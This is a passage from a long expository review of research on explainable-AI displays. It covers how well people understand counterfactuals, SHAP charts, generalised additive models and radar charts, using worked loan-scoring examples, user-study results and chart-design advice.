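The most favourable result comes from Kuhl and colleagues' 2023 game, the Alien Zoo. Players feed imaginary creatures a mixture of five plants, and a hidden model determines whether the pack grows or shrinks. After every two rounds, all players saw their past choices, and half also saw a counterfactual, a diet that would have worked better. Kuhl and colleagues recruited 45 people through Mechanical Turk for the first experiment and analysed data from 39. Each player started with 20 creatures. After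 twelve rounds, every player without counterfactuals was down to two, the lowest number the game allowed, while the packs of those with counterfactuals had grown on average. Players with counterfactuals were also better at identifying which plants mattered. Those without them did so badly that the researchers ran a second experiment with a simpler rule, again recruiting 45 people.

Cau and Spano (2025) report less encouraging results in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. They asked 288 people from Prolific, another recruitment site, to approve or reject eight loan applications after eight practice cases. Some had no AI help, some saw only the AI's prediction with its confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four kinds of explanation. The AI was right in five of the eight cases. People who saw counterfactuals said they had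 more trouble understanding their explanations than people who saw SHAP charts. They also said they had more trouble understanding the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy than people who saw these without an explanation.

That finding concerns subjective understanding. Participants rated how far they agreed that the information was "easy to understand", but nobody tested what they had understood. Cau and Spano also report that counterfactuals improved the accuracy of decisions. In the planned analysis, however, this result (p = 0.015) missed the threshold they had set (0.01), and it passed only in a later analysis that separated the AI's correct predictions from its wrong ones.

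Much of the conflict comes from whether researchers measured how clear an explanation felt or how much it helped. People can make better decisions with an explanation they find difficult, and can learn very little from one they find clear. In Kölmel and colleagues' study, students with fixed settings rated their understanding highest but scored no better than the rest.

The tasks also differed in how directly people could use the explanation. In the Alien Zoo, players could copy the better diet in the next round, a hint the comparison group didn't have. Bove's participants could look for the answer on the page. Röber and colleagues' participants had to apply what they had learned to new houses, and the benefit disappeared. Kuhl and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Dai and colleagues in which people made predictions and diagnoses about equally well with counterfactuals or plain descriptions.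 But they also cite a 2022 experiment by Warren and colleagues in which counterfactuals did help people predict whether a system would judge a driver to be over the alcohol limit. Counterfactuals can therefore teach people something they can use in new cases, but a design team can't assume they will.

Readers' existing beliefs may also matter. People have no preconceptions about feeding aliens, but most have some idea of what makes a house expensive or a borrower risky. They can make reasonable guesses about prices and credit risk without an explanation, which leaves less room for improvement.

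None of these five studies recruited practitioners. The students in Kölmel and colleagues' study had technical training, but most knew little or nothing about explainable AI, and the other participants were lay people. A loan officer would know lending and see many more cases, and so might spot an implausible suggestion that a volunteer would miss. The officer might also start to treat the input that appears most often in these explanations as the bank's main reason for refusing people, when it may appear often only because the search settings favor changing it.

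## Showing how much each input contributed

A contribution chart shows a loan officer how much each input counted towards the score the applicant actually got, which a counterfactual doesn't. But the chart's SHAP values are hard to read correctly without knowing how they are calculated.

### Calculating SHAP values

Suppose a bank's model uses only income and savings to score applications from 0 to 1, with higher scores favouring approval. The average score, or base value, is 0.30. One applicant scores 0.80, so the chart has to split the 0.50 difference into a contribution from her income and one from her savings.

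To do this, the software also needs to know how she would score on one input alone. For income alone, it keeps her income, fills in the savings of other applicants one after another, and averages the resulting scores. Suppose it gets these figures:

| Inputs used | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Neither (the base value) | 0.30 |
| Income alone | 0.50 |
| Savings alone | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 |

Income's contribution depends on whether the software adds it before or after savings. If income comes first, it raises the score from 0.30 to 0.50, a gain of 0.20. If it comes after savings, it raises the score from 0.40 to 0.80, a gain of 0.40. The SHAP value for income is the average of these two gains, 0.30. Savings adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after income, so its SHAP value is 0.20. Together, the two values account for the full increase from 0.30 to 0.80.

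Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the general formula, which in words is:

SHAP value of an input = average over all orders of [v(earlier inputs and this one) − v(earlier inputs)]

Here v is the score the software gets from a given set of inputs. Ten inputs have 3,628,800 possible orders. For models built from decision trees, a shortcut gives exact values. For many other models, the software tries only a sample of combinations, so the bars include some sampling error.

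In the example, income alone raises the score by 0.20 and savings alone raises it by 0.10. Together they raise it by 0.50, which is 0.20 more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP splits this extra 0.20 equally between them, so a third of the bar for income and half of the bar for savings depend on the other input, but the chart doesn't show this.

### Four ways to misread a bar

Without the applicant's income, her score would fall by 0.40, from 0.80 to the 0.40 she gets for savings alone. The bar for income is 0.30 long, so an officer might wrongly tell her that the score would fall by 0.30. Without her savings, it would fall by 0.30, not 0.20. The two drops add up to 0.70, which is more than the whole gap, just as the losses from removing a bandit's offers one at a time don't add up to its uplift. The bars for context fields on Metica's dashboard measure removal, so a marketer who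 has learned to read SHAP charts could easily misread them.

Readers might find removal values easier to understand than SHAP values, because removal values answer a question people often ask. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested this with members of the public and medical students in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. Participants read about fictitious patients, such as a 65-year-old heavy smoker who had trouble swallowing, and saw the cancer risk calculated by an algorithm called QCancer. Some explanations were SHAP charts, while others showed, as a chart or in words, how the risk would change if one fact about the patient matched a healthy 40-year-old. Participants said they understood the removal values better and trusted them more, but when the researchers compared the formats separately, only the written version beat the SHAP chart. The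 advantage may therefore have come from the written format rather than from how the values were calculated. The study had no written version of the SHAP values, because the researchers thought most people wouldn't understand one.

A bar's units can also mislead. Many models that predict probabilities add up their inputs in log-odds, and the software may draw the SHAP values on that scale. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Someone who reads a log-odds bar as a change in probability will be wrong, because the change also depends on the starting probability. A bar of length 1 can raise a 50% chance to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%.

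Another problem is that when inputs tend to rise and fall together, their contributions can depend on how the software fills in missing inputs. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have high incomes and high savings, and the other half have neither. The model ignores savings and gives 0.80 to high earners and 0.20 to everyone else, so the base value is 0.50. A high earner's score is 0.30 above that, and the chart divides the difference between income and savings. If the software fills in missing inputs from all applicants, income gets the full 0.30 and savings gets zero. If it fills them in only from applicants who match on the inputs already in use, either input alone gives a score of 0.80, because everyone with high savings also has a high income. Each input then gets 0.15.

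According to Sarpong and Commey, these two methods agree only when the inputs are independent. Both methods are valid, but they have different drawbacks. Filling in values from everyone shows what the model uses, but it tests the model on people who don't exist, such as high earners with no savings. Filling in values from similar people avoids this but can give a sizeable bar to an input the model ignores. An auditor checking whether a model uses applicants' sex could reach opposite conclusions depending on the method, so the page should name the method used.

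The most serious misreading is to treat a bar as evidence about the world when it describes only the model. Suppose a model predicts which customers will leave a phone company, and the number of complaints has a large bar. Closing the complaints line would shorten the bar but probably wouldn't keep any customers. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that used SHAP or a similar method called LIME. Of these, 42.5% treated explanations of a model as evidence about the data itself, such as what drives hotel guests' satisfaction. In leading journals the share was about 16%.

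Wang and colleagues then simulated 81 datasets in which they knew the real relationships. The explanations often looked right on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. Among the properties of the data, correlation between inputs was the main cause of these errors. Several models can also be equally accurate while relying on different inputs, so a chart of one model shows only one possible account. A team can train several such models and compare their charts. If the charts disagree, the bars of just one are not a sound basis for a business decision.

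### Curves that are the model itself

A team that can choose its own model can avoid some of these problems with a generalised additive model, or GAM. It has the form:

g(expected result) = b + f₁(income) + f₂(savings) + …

Each f is a curve that turns one input into a contribution, b is a constant, and g sets the scale on which the contributions add up. The house-price model in Hohman and colleagues' Gamut interface had this form.

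The team can plot every curve, and together the curves make up the whole model. Suppose the income curve is at 0.20 for an applicant's income and at 0.05 for an income of $30,000. If the model adds up scores directly, earning $30,000 instead would lower her score by exactly 0.15, whatever her savings. For most models, a SHAP chart can't be used to calculate this. Günther and colleagues warn in their explanation cards that even a plot of SHAP values against an input can slope in the opposite direction from the input's effect on the score.

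A GAM can still mislead people about the world and divide credit arbitrarily among correlated inputs. When it predicts probabilities, its curves usually add up in log-odds. It leaves out interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. A GAM that adds up scores directly could not reproduce the first example, where income adds 0.20 alone and 0.40 on top of savings. Whether that matters depends on how much accuracy the simpler model loses, which the team can measure before deciding.

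### Four ways to draw the same numbers

Software for SHAP values offers several charts. They all draw on the same calculation, but different things stand out in each.

| Chart | What it shows | Easy to read | Hard to read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterfall plot | Bars form steps from the base value to the prediction | How the contributions add up | Which of two similar bars is longer, because they start in different places |
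| Force plot | Increases and decreases lie end to end on a single strip and meet at the prediction | Whether the increases outweigh the decreases | The size of small segments |
| Bar chart | One bar for each input, starting from a shared zero line | Which inputs matter most, and in which direction | How the bars lead to the prediction, unless the chart also prints it |
| Beeswarm plot | One row for each input and one dot for each case, placed by SHAP value and coloured by whether the input is high or low | Patterns across many cases | Any single case, or how inputs combine |

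Readers can also misread the steps of a waterfall plot, because only its start and end values are scores that the model gives. In the first loan example, the plot starts at 0.30, rises to 0.50 with savings and then to 0.80 with income. A reader could take 0.50 for the applicant's score on savings alone, which is actually 0.40.

Colours can also change meaning from one chart to the next. In the usual waterfall and force plots, red means that an input raised the prediction, but in a beeswarm plot it means that the input's value is high. A red dot on the left of a beeswarm plot is therefore a high value that lowered the prediction, though someone who has just looked at a waterfall plot could easily think it raised the prediction.

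A bar chart for the whole model usually shows the average of each input's SHAP values, with minus signs dropped before averaging. If owning a car adds 0.10 for half the applicants and subtracts 0.10 for the other half, its bar is 0.10 long. The bar shows that the model relies on car ownership, but not whether owning a car helps.

### Data scientists and scrambled charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested how well people who build models read these charts. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems that often come up in their work. They identified six problems from the interviews, then watched eleven other data scientists use charts to try to find them.

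The models used 1994 census records to predict whether an American earned more than $50,000. Six participants used the InterpretML package, which draws the curves of a GAM, and five used SHAP charts of a more complex model that was about equally accurate. Everyone got a printed tutorial. The researchers planted four of the six problems as faults in the data and posed the other two as questions.

| Problem | How it appeared in the study | Found by |
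| --- | --- | --- |
| Badly filled gaps | For 10% of high earners, age was 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees had three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Repeated information | Education appeared as two separate inputs | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Weekly hours fell into bands such as 30–60 and 60–90 | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | Would a model trained on 1994 data work today? | 10 of 11 |
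| Too few cases | How could 20 wrong predictions help to improve the model? | 8 of 11 |

Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success. Most of those successes came from the two questions, which a good data scientist could answer without reading a chart closely. The eleven participants spotted the four faults in the data 11 times out of a possible 44. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7 on average.

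Some participants saw a fault and explained it away. One noticed the jump at age 38, didn't know why it was there, and concluded that it "makes sense" because the chart showed it so clearly. Another assumed that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". One participant who did worry about the charts complained of needing calipers to judge the segments of a force plot. The study had no group without charts, so it can't show whether the charts helped people find more faults than they would have found from the data alone.

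Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw correct charts from one of the two tools. The others saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most.

People who saw scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so many had probably noticed something odd. But few explicitly questioned the model, the data or the tool, and as a group they were about as willing to deploy the model as people who saw the correct charts. Across the whole survey, about two thirds rated the model favourably for deployment.

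The survey also asked people to describe what the axes meant. For the chart of a single case, only 5.6% accurately described the score axis, and another 16.4% gave a correct but incomplete description. About 23% repeated the axis title, such as "SHAP value". Most of the rest didn't understand the axis, and many thought the scores were the model's predictions or the people's actual income categories. For the chart of the whole model, only 1.9% gave an accurate description.

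The researchers set a strict standard, counting an answer as accurate only if the person explained what the values represented. Someone can pick out the third-longest bar without being able to explain its value, much as Metica's interviewees ranked offers using a metric they couldn't define. But anyone who mistakes a contribution of 0.30 for a prediction of 30% will misunderstand the case, even if they rank the inputs correctly.

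People who used the GAM charts answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly than people who used SHAP charts. They also felt more confident in their understanding and found the work less demanding. When the charts were scrambled, they were more suspicious of the model. This is good evidence for the GAM package as a whole, but the two tools differed in their models, calculations and drawings, so the survey can't show which difference mattered.

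People who scored higher on the chart questions gave the model lower ratings for deployment, as did people with more years of machine-learning experience. Those who thought the explanations reasonable gave it higher ratings. Kaur and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, and it shows only a correlation. People who are careful in general may both read charts more accurately and be more hesitant to deploy a model. Still, a team has little reason to expect staff to question a bad model just because they find its charts convincing.

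### Charts that made bias visible

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) describes a later and much larger set of experiments on people without that training. It analyses answers from 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each participant saw a biased model's decisions on seven loan cases, along with a chart explaining them. In one test, the model approved 24% of men but only 1.4% of women.

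The researchers compared six charts from five tools. Participants had to say whether the model would approve the loan, which input mattered most and which inputs pushed the decision each way. The average scores were:

| Chart | Objective comprehension | Trust in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME bar chart | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 45.8 |
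| ELI5 table of contributions | 36.3 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 58.3 |
| Anchors rules | 23.0 | 53.9 |

LIME normally calculates contributions by fitting a simple model to slightly altered copies of a case. Kaufman and colleagues instead gave the charts the same contribution values wherever possible, so LIME's top score reflects its chart design rather than its calculation. Its chart has bars running left and right from a central line, a separate bar for the predicted probability and a table of the applicant's details.

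The four charts that show contributions directly scored much higher than ceteris-paribus profiles and Anchors, which leave people to work them out. Ceteris-paribus profiles show how the prediction would change as one input changes, and Anchors gives rules under which the prediction stays the same. Part of the gap may be because the questions asked about contributions. Questions about what would happen if an applicant worked more hours might have suited the profiles better.

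To test the effect of explicit numbers more directly, the researchers made a version of the profiles that showed the contributions on mouse-over. Comprehension rose by about two thirds of a standard deviation. People also saw more bias in the model and trusted it somewhat less.

Across the six original charts, too, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less. This lower trust was a sign that the charts were working, because the researchers' analysis suggests that it came from people noticing the model's bias. A further experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers kept a chart that people understood well but replaced the model with one that treated men and women more equally, trust rose by about 0.4 of a standard deviation.

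A chart can also hide bias without making people noticeably worse at reading it. The last experiment compared a chart that had extra pop-up curves with a simpler version that had no numbered axes. People understood both almost equally well, but those who saw the more complicated version perceived less bias and trusted the model more, although the model was the same. A bank that chose the chart its customers trusted more would therefore choose the one that made discrimination harder to see.

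The model used only a few inputs, and many participants probably suspected bias as soon as they saw sex on the chart. Some called even the fairer model discriminatory for that reason. Bias from a less familiar source, such as postcode, might be harder to spot with any of these charts.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding of the model were only weakly related to their scores. They often said colour helped, but some found it odd that the SHAP charts used red for contributions that favoured approval. Few found the base value useful, but it may be better to explain it more clearly than to remove it, since nobody can tell what the bars add up to without it.

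### The chart that clinicians preferred

Clinicians can be good at reading SHAP charts and still prefer a format they read less well. Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues surveyed 206 clinicians about a model that estimates whether an intensive-care patient will need a breathing tube within the next hour. The model uses ten measurements from the previous six hours, including heart rate and oxygen supply. The researchers adapted SHAP values to show changes over this period in three formats, including a heatmap that combined the measurements with their contributions.

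The trade-press summary *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk* gives the results:

| Format | Correct answers | Preferred by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force plot | 92% | 30% |
| Bar chart | 90% | 15% |
| Heatmap | 76% | 55% |

The heatmap also got the highest ratings for usefulness and ease of use. Clinicians liked seeing a patient's measurements and the model's reasoning in one place, and with practice they might have learned to read it as accurately as the other formats. The survey had only seven comprehension questions, so one or two hard ones about the heatmap could also explain much of the gap in accuracy. But a hospital that asked only about preference would have chosen the format with the most wrong answers.

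A short explanation may fix some problems. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular professionals, several participants were at first unsure about the labels and units on a SHAP chart. One said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." After someone explained the chart, most called it intuitive and praised its bars and colours for giving a quick overview. Some also wanted to see normal ranges for the patient's measurements. But nobody tested whether they read the chart correctly. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, most of the data scientists couldn't describe the score axis even with a tutorial.

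### Scales that change from case to case

Practitioners usually read contribution charts one case after another, and the software may rescale the axis each time. Income might add 0.40 for one applicant and 0.02 for the next. If income has the longest bar in both charts, and each chart draws its longest bar at full width, the two bars look the same.

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, saw people make this mistake. They gave 46 people with technical backgrounds either SHAP or LIME charts of a model that sorted Boston homes into three price classes. Participants in a trial run had relied on what they already believed about inputs such as crime rates, so the researchers replaced the input names with F1 to F5. Several people with SHAP charts said that the changing scales had led them to mistake small contributions for large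 ones.

Overall, the two groups understood the charts about equally well. But the average score of people with SHAP charts fell from 8.18 for a home the model classified confidently to 5.55 for a close call. This is worrying because a practitioner's judgment matters most in close calls. People also judged their own performance poorly. Fifteen of the 20 participants whom the researchers asked said the confident case was harder, and none of those 15 had answered the questions about the close call correctly.

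Jalali and colleagues also tried adding examples that the model got wrong and examples just across the boundary between price classes. The number of people who answered correctly rose from 4 to 15 with LIME and from 7 to 12 with SHAP. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because participants were answering the same questions about the same homes for the second time. Adding a few wrong predictions to a training page is still worth trying, since it takes little effort.

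### How inputs work together

A practitioner can learn from a SHAP chart that income and savings both mattered, but not that each contributed more because of the other. Two small studies suggest that even specialists find such interactions hard to read when a display shows them.

*FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025) presents a tool that adds one input at a time. For bicycle rentals, it starts with a curve of rentals by hour, which peaks at commuting times. When the user adds "weekend", a new curve shows a single afternoon peak, and adding "winter" changes the curve again. All five machine-learning experts who tried the tool could use these curves, though some needed help once there were several inputs. But all five struggled with an optional view that separated an input's own effect from its interaction with the others, and only three eventually felt that they understood it.

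*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that places several kinds of explanation side by side, using coloured cells for contributions and squares for the rules in which an input appears. Two visualisation experts and a meteorologist tried it on a model that compares weather simulations with observations. All three agreed that they could identify which inputs drove a prediction, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made it. The other two were unsure. The meteorologist, the only one who worked with this weather data, found it hard to connect the rules with the contributions.

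The studies had five and three participants, so their results can only suggest where the difficulty lies. The results are consistent with how SHAP values are calculated. Readers can quickly find the longest bar, but explaining a prediction may require knowing how the inputs act in combination, which the bars don't show.

One solution is to draw a separate curve for each situation. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a model that works much like a GAM but can have several curves for one input. For bicycle rentals, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. Models that handle interactions between pairs of inputs usually need a heatmap for each pair, which would mean seven heatmaps for the hour alone.

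In a test with 25 participants, people answered questions more accurately from the separate curves than from the heatmaps. The comparison was with heatmaps, so it doesn't show that separate curves are easier to read than a SHAP chart. On the rental data, the new model closed 83% of the accuracy gap between an ordinary GAM and a model that uses pairs. For the loan model, the bank could draw one income curve for applicants with substantial savings and another for everyone else. An officer could then see that income counts for more in the first group without learning what an interaction is.

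### Choosing what to draw

For a single decision, a bar chart with a shared zero line and printed numbers is a sensible default. A waterfall or force plot would probably work nearly as well. Both scored close to the best chart in Kaufman and colleagues' experiments, and clinicians read a force plot as accurately as a bar chart. Printing the contributions seems to matter more than the choice among these three charts.

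The chart should also show where the bars start and end in ordinary words, such as "average applicant" and "this applicant", instead of "base value" and "model output". If officers will want to know what happens without an input, the page should give them that number, because they can't work it out from the bar:

| | Contribution to the score | Score without this input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average applicant | 0.30 | |
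| Income | +0.30 | 0.40 |
| Savings | +0.20 | 0.50 |
| **This applicant** | **0.80** | |

Nobody seems to have tested this layout, and two columns that don't match could confuse people. If a team finds that they do, it should keep only the column that fits the officers' question.

The charts for all cases should use the same scale, even if some end up with very short bars, because short bars show that no input moved the score much. For a model that predicts probabilities, the software should calculate the contributions in percentage points from the start, because converting each log-odds bar separately would give numbers that no longer add up.

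Each colour should have one meaning throughout the page, and red is a poor choice for inputs that help the applicant. Where two inputs carry nearly the same information, such as years of education and highest qualification, showing one bar for both is safer than splitting the credit arbitrarily between two. The software can calculate a single Shapley value for the group.

The bank could add a note under the chart: "These bars show how the model scored this application, not what would happen if the applicant earned or saved more." An officer who needs to advise an applicant about such changes should use a counterfactual explanation instead.

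## When to use a radar chart

People can compare bars easily when the bars start from the same line. A radar chart arranges its values around a centre, so they have no shared baseline. It is compact and eye-catching, but people usually read it more slowly than a straight chart, and often less accurately. A radar chart is easier to justify when the task is to find items with similar overall patterns.

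### Two charts with one name

The usual radar chart plots values on spokes and joins them into a polygon. A studio could use one to compare two games on downloads, daily players and spending. Metica's radar chart instead shows each group of players as a dot in the segment for that group's best offer. The larger that offer's percentage uplift over the original, the farther the dot is from the center.

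Han, McNutt and Isaacs (2026), in *On Defining Chart Type Boundaries*, define a radar chart by three features: at least three equally spaced axes with a shared origin, values placed directly on those axes, and lines that join neighbouring values. Metica's chart has no joining lines, and its dots lie inside segments instead of on axes that each measure something different, so it is closer to a scatter plot bent into a circle. Han and colleagues warn that findings about one variant may not apply to every chart with the same name.

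Metica's chart has no polygon, so findings about the shape or area of a radar chart's polygon don't apply to it. Findings about judging distance from a centre probably do, because people have to judge that distance in both charts.

### The order of the spokes changes the polygon

A polygon on spokes is made up of triangles, one between each pair of neighbouring spokes. With n equally spaced spokes and values r₁ to rₙ, its area is:

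area = ½ × sin(2π/n) × (r₁r₂ + r₂r₃ + … + rₙr₁)

The area of the shape on a radar chart depends on the order of the spokes, because the area formula multiplies each value by its neighbours. With six spokes, the area is the sum of those products times half of sin(2π/6), or about 0.433. If three values are 1 and three are 0.2, the area is about 1.07 when the 1s are side by side and 0.52 when the two values alternate.

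| Order around the circle | Sum of the products | Area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| 1, 0.2, 1, 0.2, 1, 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.52 |

The polygon is a lopsided lump when equal values are adjacent and a three-pointed star half as large when they alternate. The designer's choice of spoke order therefore affects any comparison of two games by the size of their polygons.

The polygon's area also exaggerates differences. Doubling every value multiplies each product of neighboring values by four, so a game that does twice as well on everything gets a polygon four times as large. If all six values are 1 and one drops to zero, the average falls by a sixth but the area falls by a third, because two triangles disappear.

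*The Stellar Chart*, an article in the data visualisation magazine *Nightingale*, uses real figures for Canadian graduate students in eight fields of study to show how the order of the fields changes the polygon's shape. In one order it looks like an eight-sided hat, and in another it looks like a triangle. The article's other criticism is that the joining lines suggest values change gradually from one field to the next, when there is nothing in between.

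No ordering of a radar chart's axes is neutral. *Evaluating Ordering Strategies of Star Glyph Axes* (2019) describes several strategies for ordering the axes of star glyphs (small radar charts used as symbols), including putting similar quantities together, creating spikes and making the shape symmetrical. According to *Shape-driven Coordinate Ordering for Star Glyph Sets via Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the order strongly influences how people see the glyphs when they search for similar cases or sort them into groups. A team that uses polygons should at least choose one order before looking at the results and keep it on every chart.

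*Clinical indicators associated with pain trajectories in non-specific neck pain* (2026) presents a radar chart with 22 spokes for showing a patient's results. Some of the indicators, such as stress and headache, run from 0 to 10, while others are yes-or-no answers. A yes-or-no answer can only be at one of two points on its spoke, so a few neighbouring answers could make the polygon much larger without the patient being much worse. The polygon's area therefore has no clear meaning, though a clinician could still use the chart to look for indicators with high values.

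### Dots in segments

Metica's chart avoids the problem of area but has three others.

A radar chart has too little room near its centre. On a chart with a radius of 4 cm and four segments, each segment is about 6 cm wide at the rim, enough for some thirty 2 mm dots. Half a centimetre from the centre, only three fit. Dots for small uplifts are therefore more crowded than dots for large ones. If the dots are evenly distributed by uplift, the inner half of the scale contains half of them in a quarter of the area, so they look three times as dense as those in the outer half. Adding more offers makes the crowding worse. Maher and colleagues say that the chart doesn't naturally extend beyond about twenty options. With twenty segments, a 2 mm dot would be too wide for a segment half a centimetre from the centre.

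A dot's angle within its segment has no defined meaning. Dots at opposite edges of a segment can have the same best offer and the same uplift, and dots that almost touch across a border have different best offers. Readers who see a cluster may think its players have something in common, but the software may have placed the dots there only because there was space.

The most serious problem concerns the baseline arm. If the original offer is still the best one for some players, its uplift over itself is zero, however well it does. In the earlier coin example, the original price was $0.99, and the three groups of players would appear like this:

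| Group | Segment | Uplift over $0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: phone, never bought | $0.99 | 0% |
| B: phone, bought before | $2.99 | 100% |
| C: tablet, bought before | $9.99 | 300% |

Group A's dot has to sit at the centre, where all the segments meet. Removing the $0.99 offer would cost 5 cents per player, while removing the $2.99 offer would cost only 1 cent. But a marketer looking for weak offers would probably pick $0.99, since all its dots have to stay at the centre. Metica's three interviewees all worked out how to judge offers from this chart, but judging the baseline this way would be risky even for someone who understood the dots perfectly.

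The chart can't show a negative uplift, because the original offer is always one of the candidates for best offer. If all four prices worked equally well and their estimates were equally noisy, chance would still make one price look best for each group, and about three quarters of the dots would land away from the centre. Unless the software estimates the uplift from separate data, the chart can show many gains even when the bandit has achieved none.

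### How well people read circular charts

*Towards Adaptive Information Visualization* (Toker, Conati et al., 2012) compared radar graphs with bar graphs. Its 35 participants looked at students' marks in eight courses and answered questions such as how many of a student's marks were below the class average. They took 14.25 seconds on average with bar graphs and 19 seconds with radar graphs. Time was the main measure because participants could take as long as they needed to get the answer right.

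Toker and colleagues found no significant difference between radar charts and bar charts on harder questions, which required comparing two students with each other and with the class average. Radar charts may be as good as bar charts for such comparisons. But everyone had answered the easier questions first, so practice could have removed the difference, as the researchers acknowledge.

In the same study, readers always answered the simple questions faster with bars, but the difference was smaller among people with high perceptual speed (how quickly someone can compare simple figures). People with better visual working memory (how much of an image someone can hold in mind) liked radar graphs more. So did people who considered themselves experts in using them, though their expertise had no significant effect on speed. A dashboard's designer may well be one of these experts, and their liking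 for the chart is poor evidence that a marketer will read it well.

Radar charts can also perform worse than other circular charts. *Off the Radar* (Albo, Lanir and colleagues, 2016) reports a controlled experiment on charts for composite indicators, which combine several measures into one index. It compared radar charts with circle charts and with flower charts like those in the OECD's Better Life Index. The radar chart was the least effective and the least liked. Neither of the other two was better on every task, but participants strongly preferred the flower chart. Since all three designs were circular, the circular layout alone can't explain the radar chart's poor result. The experiment didn't include a bar chart, so it doesn't show whether flower charts are a good choice overall or just better than radar charts.

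Bar charts are also harder to read when they are bent into a circle. Tandon, Abdul-Rahman and Borgo (2022), in *Measuring Effects of Spatial Visualization and Domain on Visualization Task Performance*, tested 90 people, 30 each from business, law and politics, and mathematics and computing. Each question required reading two bar charts of COVID-19 figures. One was always upright, and the other was upright, sideways or in one of two circular layouts. With circular layouts, people were about 10 percentage points less accurate and took five or six seconds longer.

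The business group, the closest to Metica's marketers, was 9.8 points less accurate and 5.9 seconds slower. People who did well on a spatial test that involved imagining folded paper lost as much accuracy as those who did badly. Some of the drop in performance may have come from switching between a straight chart and a circular one. The experiment tested bars rather than polygons or dots, but it suggests that the circular layout itself causes difficulty.

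### Why half full looks like a third

Filled shapes add another error. In *Rose Charts* (2025), Kiesel, Riehmann and Froehlich tested a circular chart whose sectors have equal angles and fill outwards from the centre. They asked 100 people recruited online to estimate how full one of six sectors was, and to do the same with bars.

When the radius represented the value, people read 50% as about 35% on average. That estimate lies between the true value and the filled share of the sector's area, which is only 25% at half the radius. The relative error was largest near the centre, where people underestimated values below 20% by 60% to 80% of the true value. With bars, estimates of low values were off by less than 3 percentage points.

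Scaling the sectors by area, with a correction for how people perceive area, would cut the error in the middle of the range from about 15 points to about 5. Kiesel and colleagues still recommend bars whenever possible. If a rose chart is necessary, they suggest adding grid lines and leaving the centre empty, though they haven't tested the empty centre.

These results don't apply directly to Metica's dots, which have no filled area that could mislead readers. They are more worrying for filled polygons, whose area also grows with the square of the values, but the experiment didn't test polygons.

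### Remembering the offer but not the uplift

In the experiment closest to Metica's chart, Diehl, Beck and Burch compared a square grid with a circle divided into sectors and rings (*Uncovering Strengths and Weaknesses of Radial Visualizations*, 2010). They analysed answers from 674 online participants, who saw one or three coloured cells for a second, then a blank screen. The diagram then reappeared elsewhere with one of the coloured cells missing, and participants had to click where it had been.

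Participants were right 60% of the time with the square grid and 55% with the circle. Correct answers took 1.42 seconds with the grid and 1.66 seconds with the circle. The circle did slightly better when people had only one cell to remember. In a longer experiment with 21 people, nearly all from computer science, the two layouts did about equally well on an empty background, but the square grid was clearly better when other cells were shaded grey. A chart of a real bandit would have many dots, so it is more like the shaded version. Practice helped about equally with both layouts, so there is little reason to expect regular users to overcome the circle's disadvantage.

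In the online experiment, people clicked in the right sector 76% of the time but in the right ring only 62%. On Metica's chart, the sector represents the offer and the ring represents the uplift, so a marketer who looks away from the chart is more likely to remember which offer suited a group than how much it gained. The comparison is imperfect because Diehl and colleagues' circles had as many sectors as rings. A chart of four prices has only four sectors, which should make the sector even easier to remember.

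Diehl and colleagues advise designers to leave the innermost ring empty. In Metica's chart, zero could lie on a small inner circle instead of at the centre. Group A's dot would then appear inside the $0.99 segment, and small uplifts would have more room. But readers would have to measure from the inner circle, and the baseline would still show no uplift.

### When star shapes won

The best evidence in favour of polygons comes from *Kiviat Defense*, in which Mantovani, Wentzel and colleagues asked 40 people, most of whom knew data visualisation well, to find the three patients most similar to a given one. Each patient had seven measurements. One display showed every patient as a small filled polygon in a grid. Another used parallel coordinates, where each patient is a line crossing seven vertical axes and all the lines are drawn on the same chart.

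The researchers ranked the patients by their calculated similarity to the target and measured how many places too low people's choices were:

| Display | Error with 16 patients | Error with 36 patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filled polygons, side by side | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Spokes without an outline, side by side | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Parallel coordinates, overlaid | 4.0 | 10.8 |

Polygons more than halved the error in the larger set, and more participants named them the easiest display. The ranking of the displays stayed the same when the researchers calculated similarity differently.

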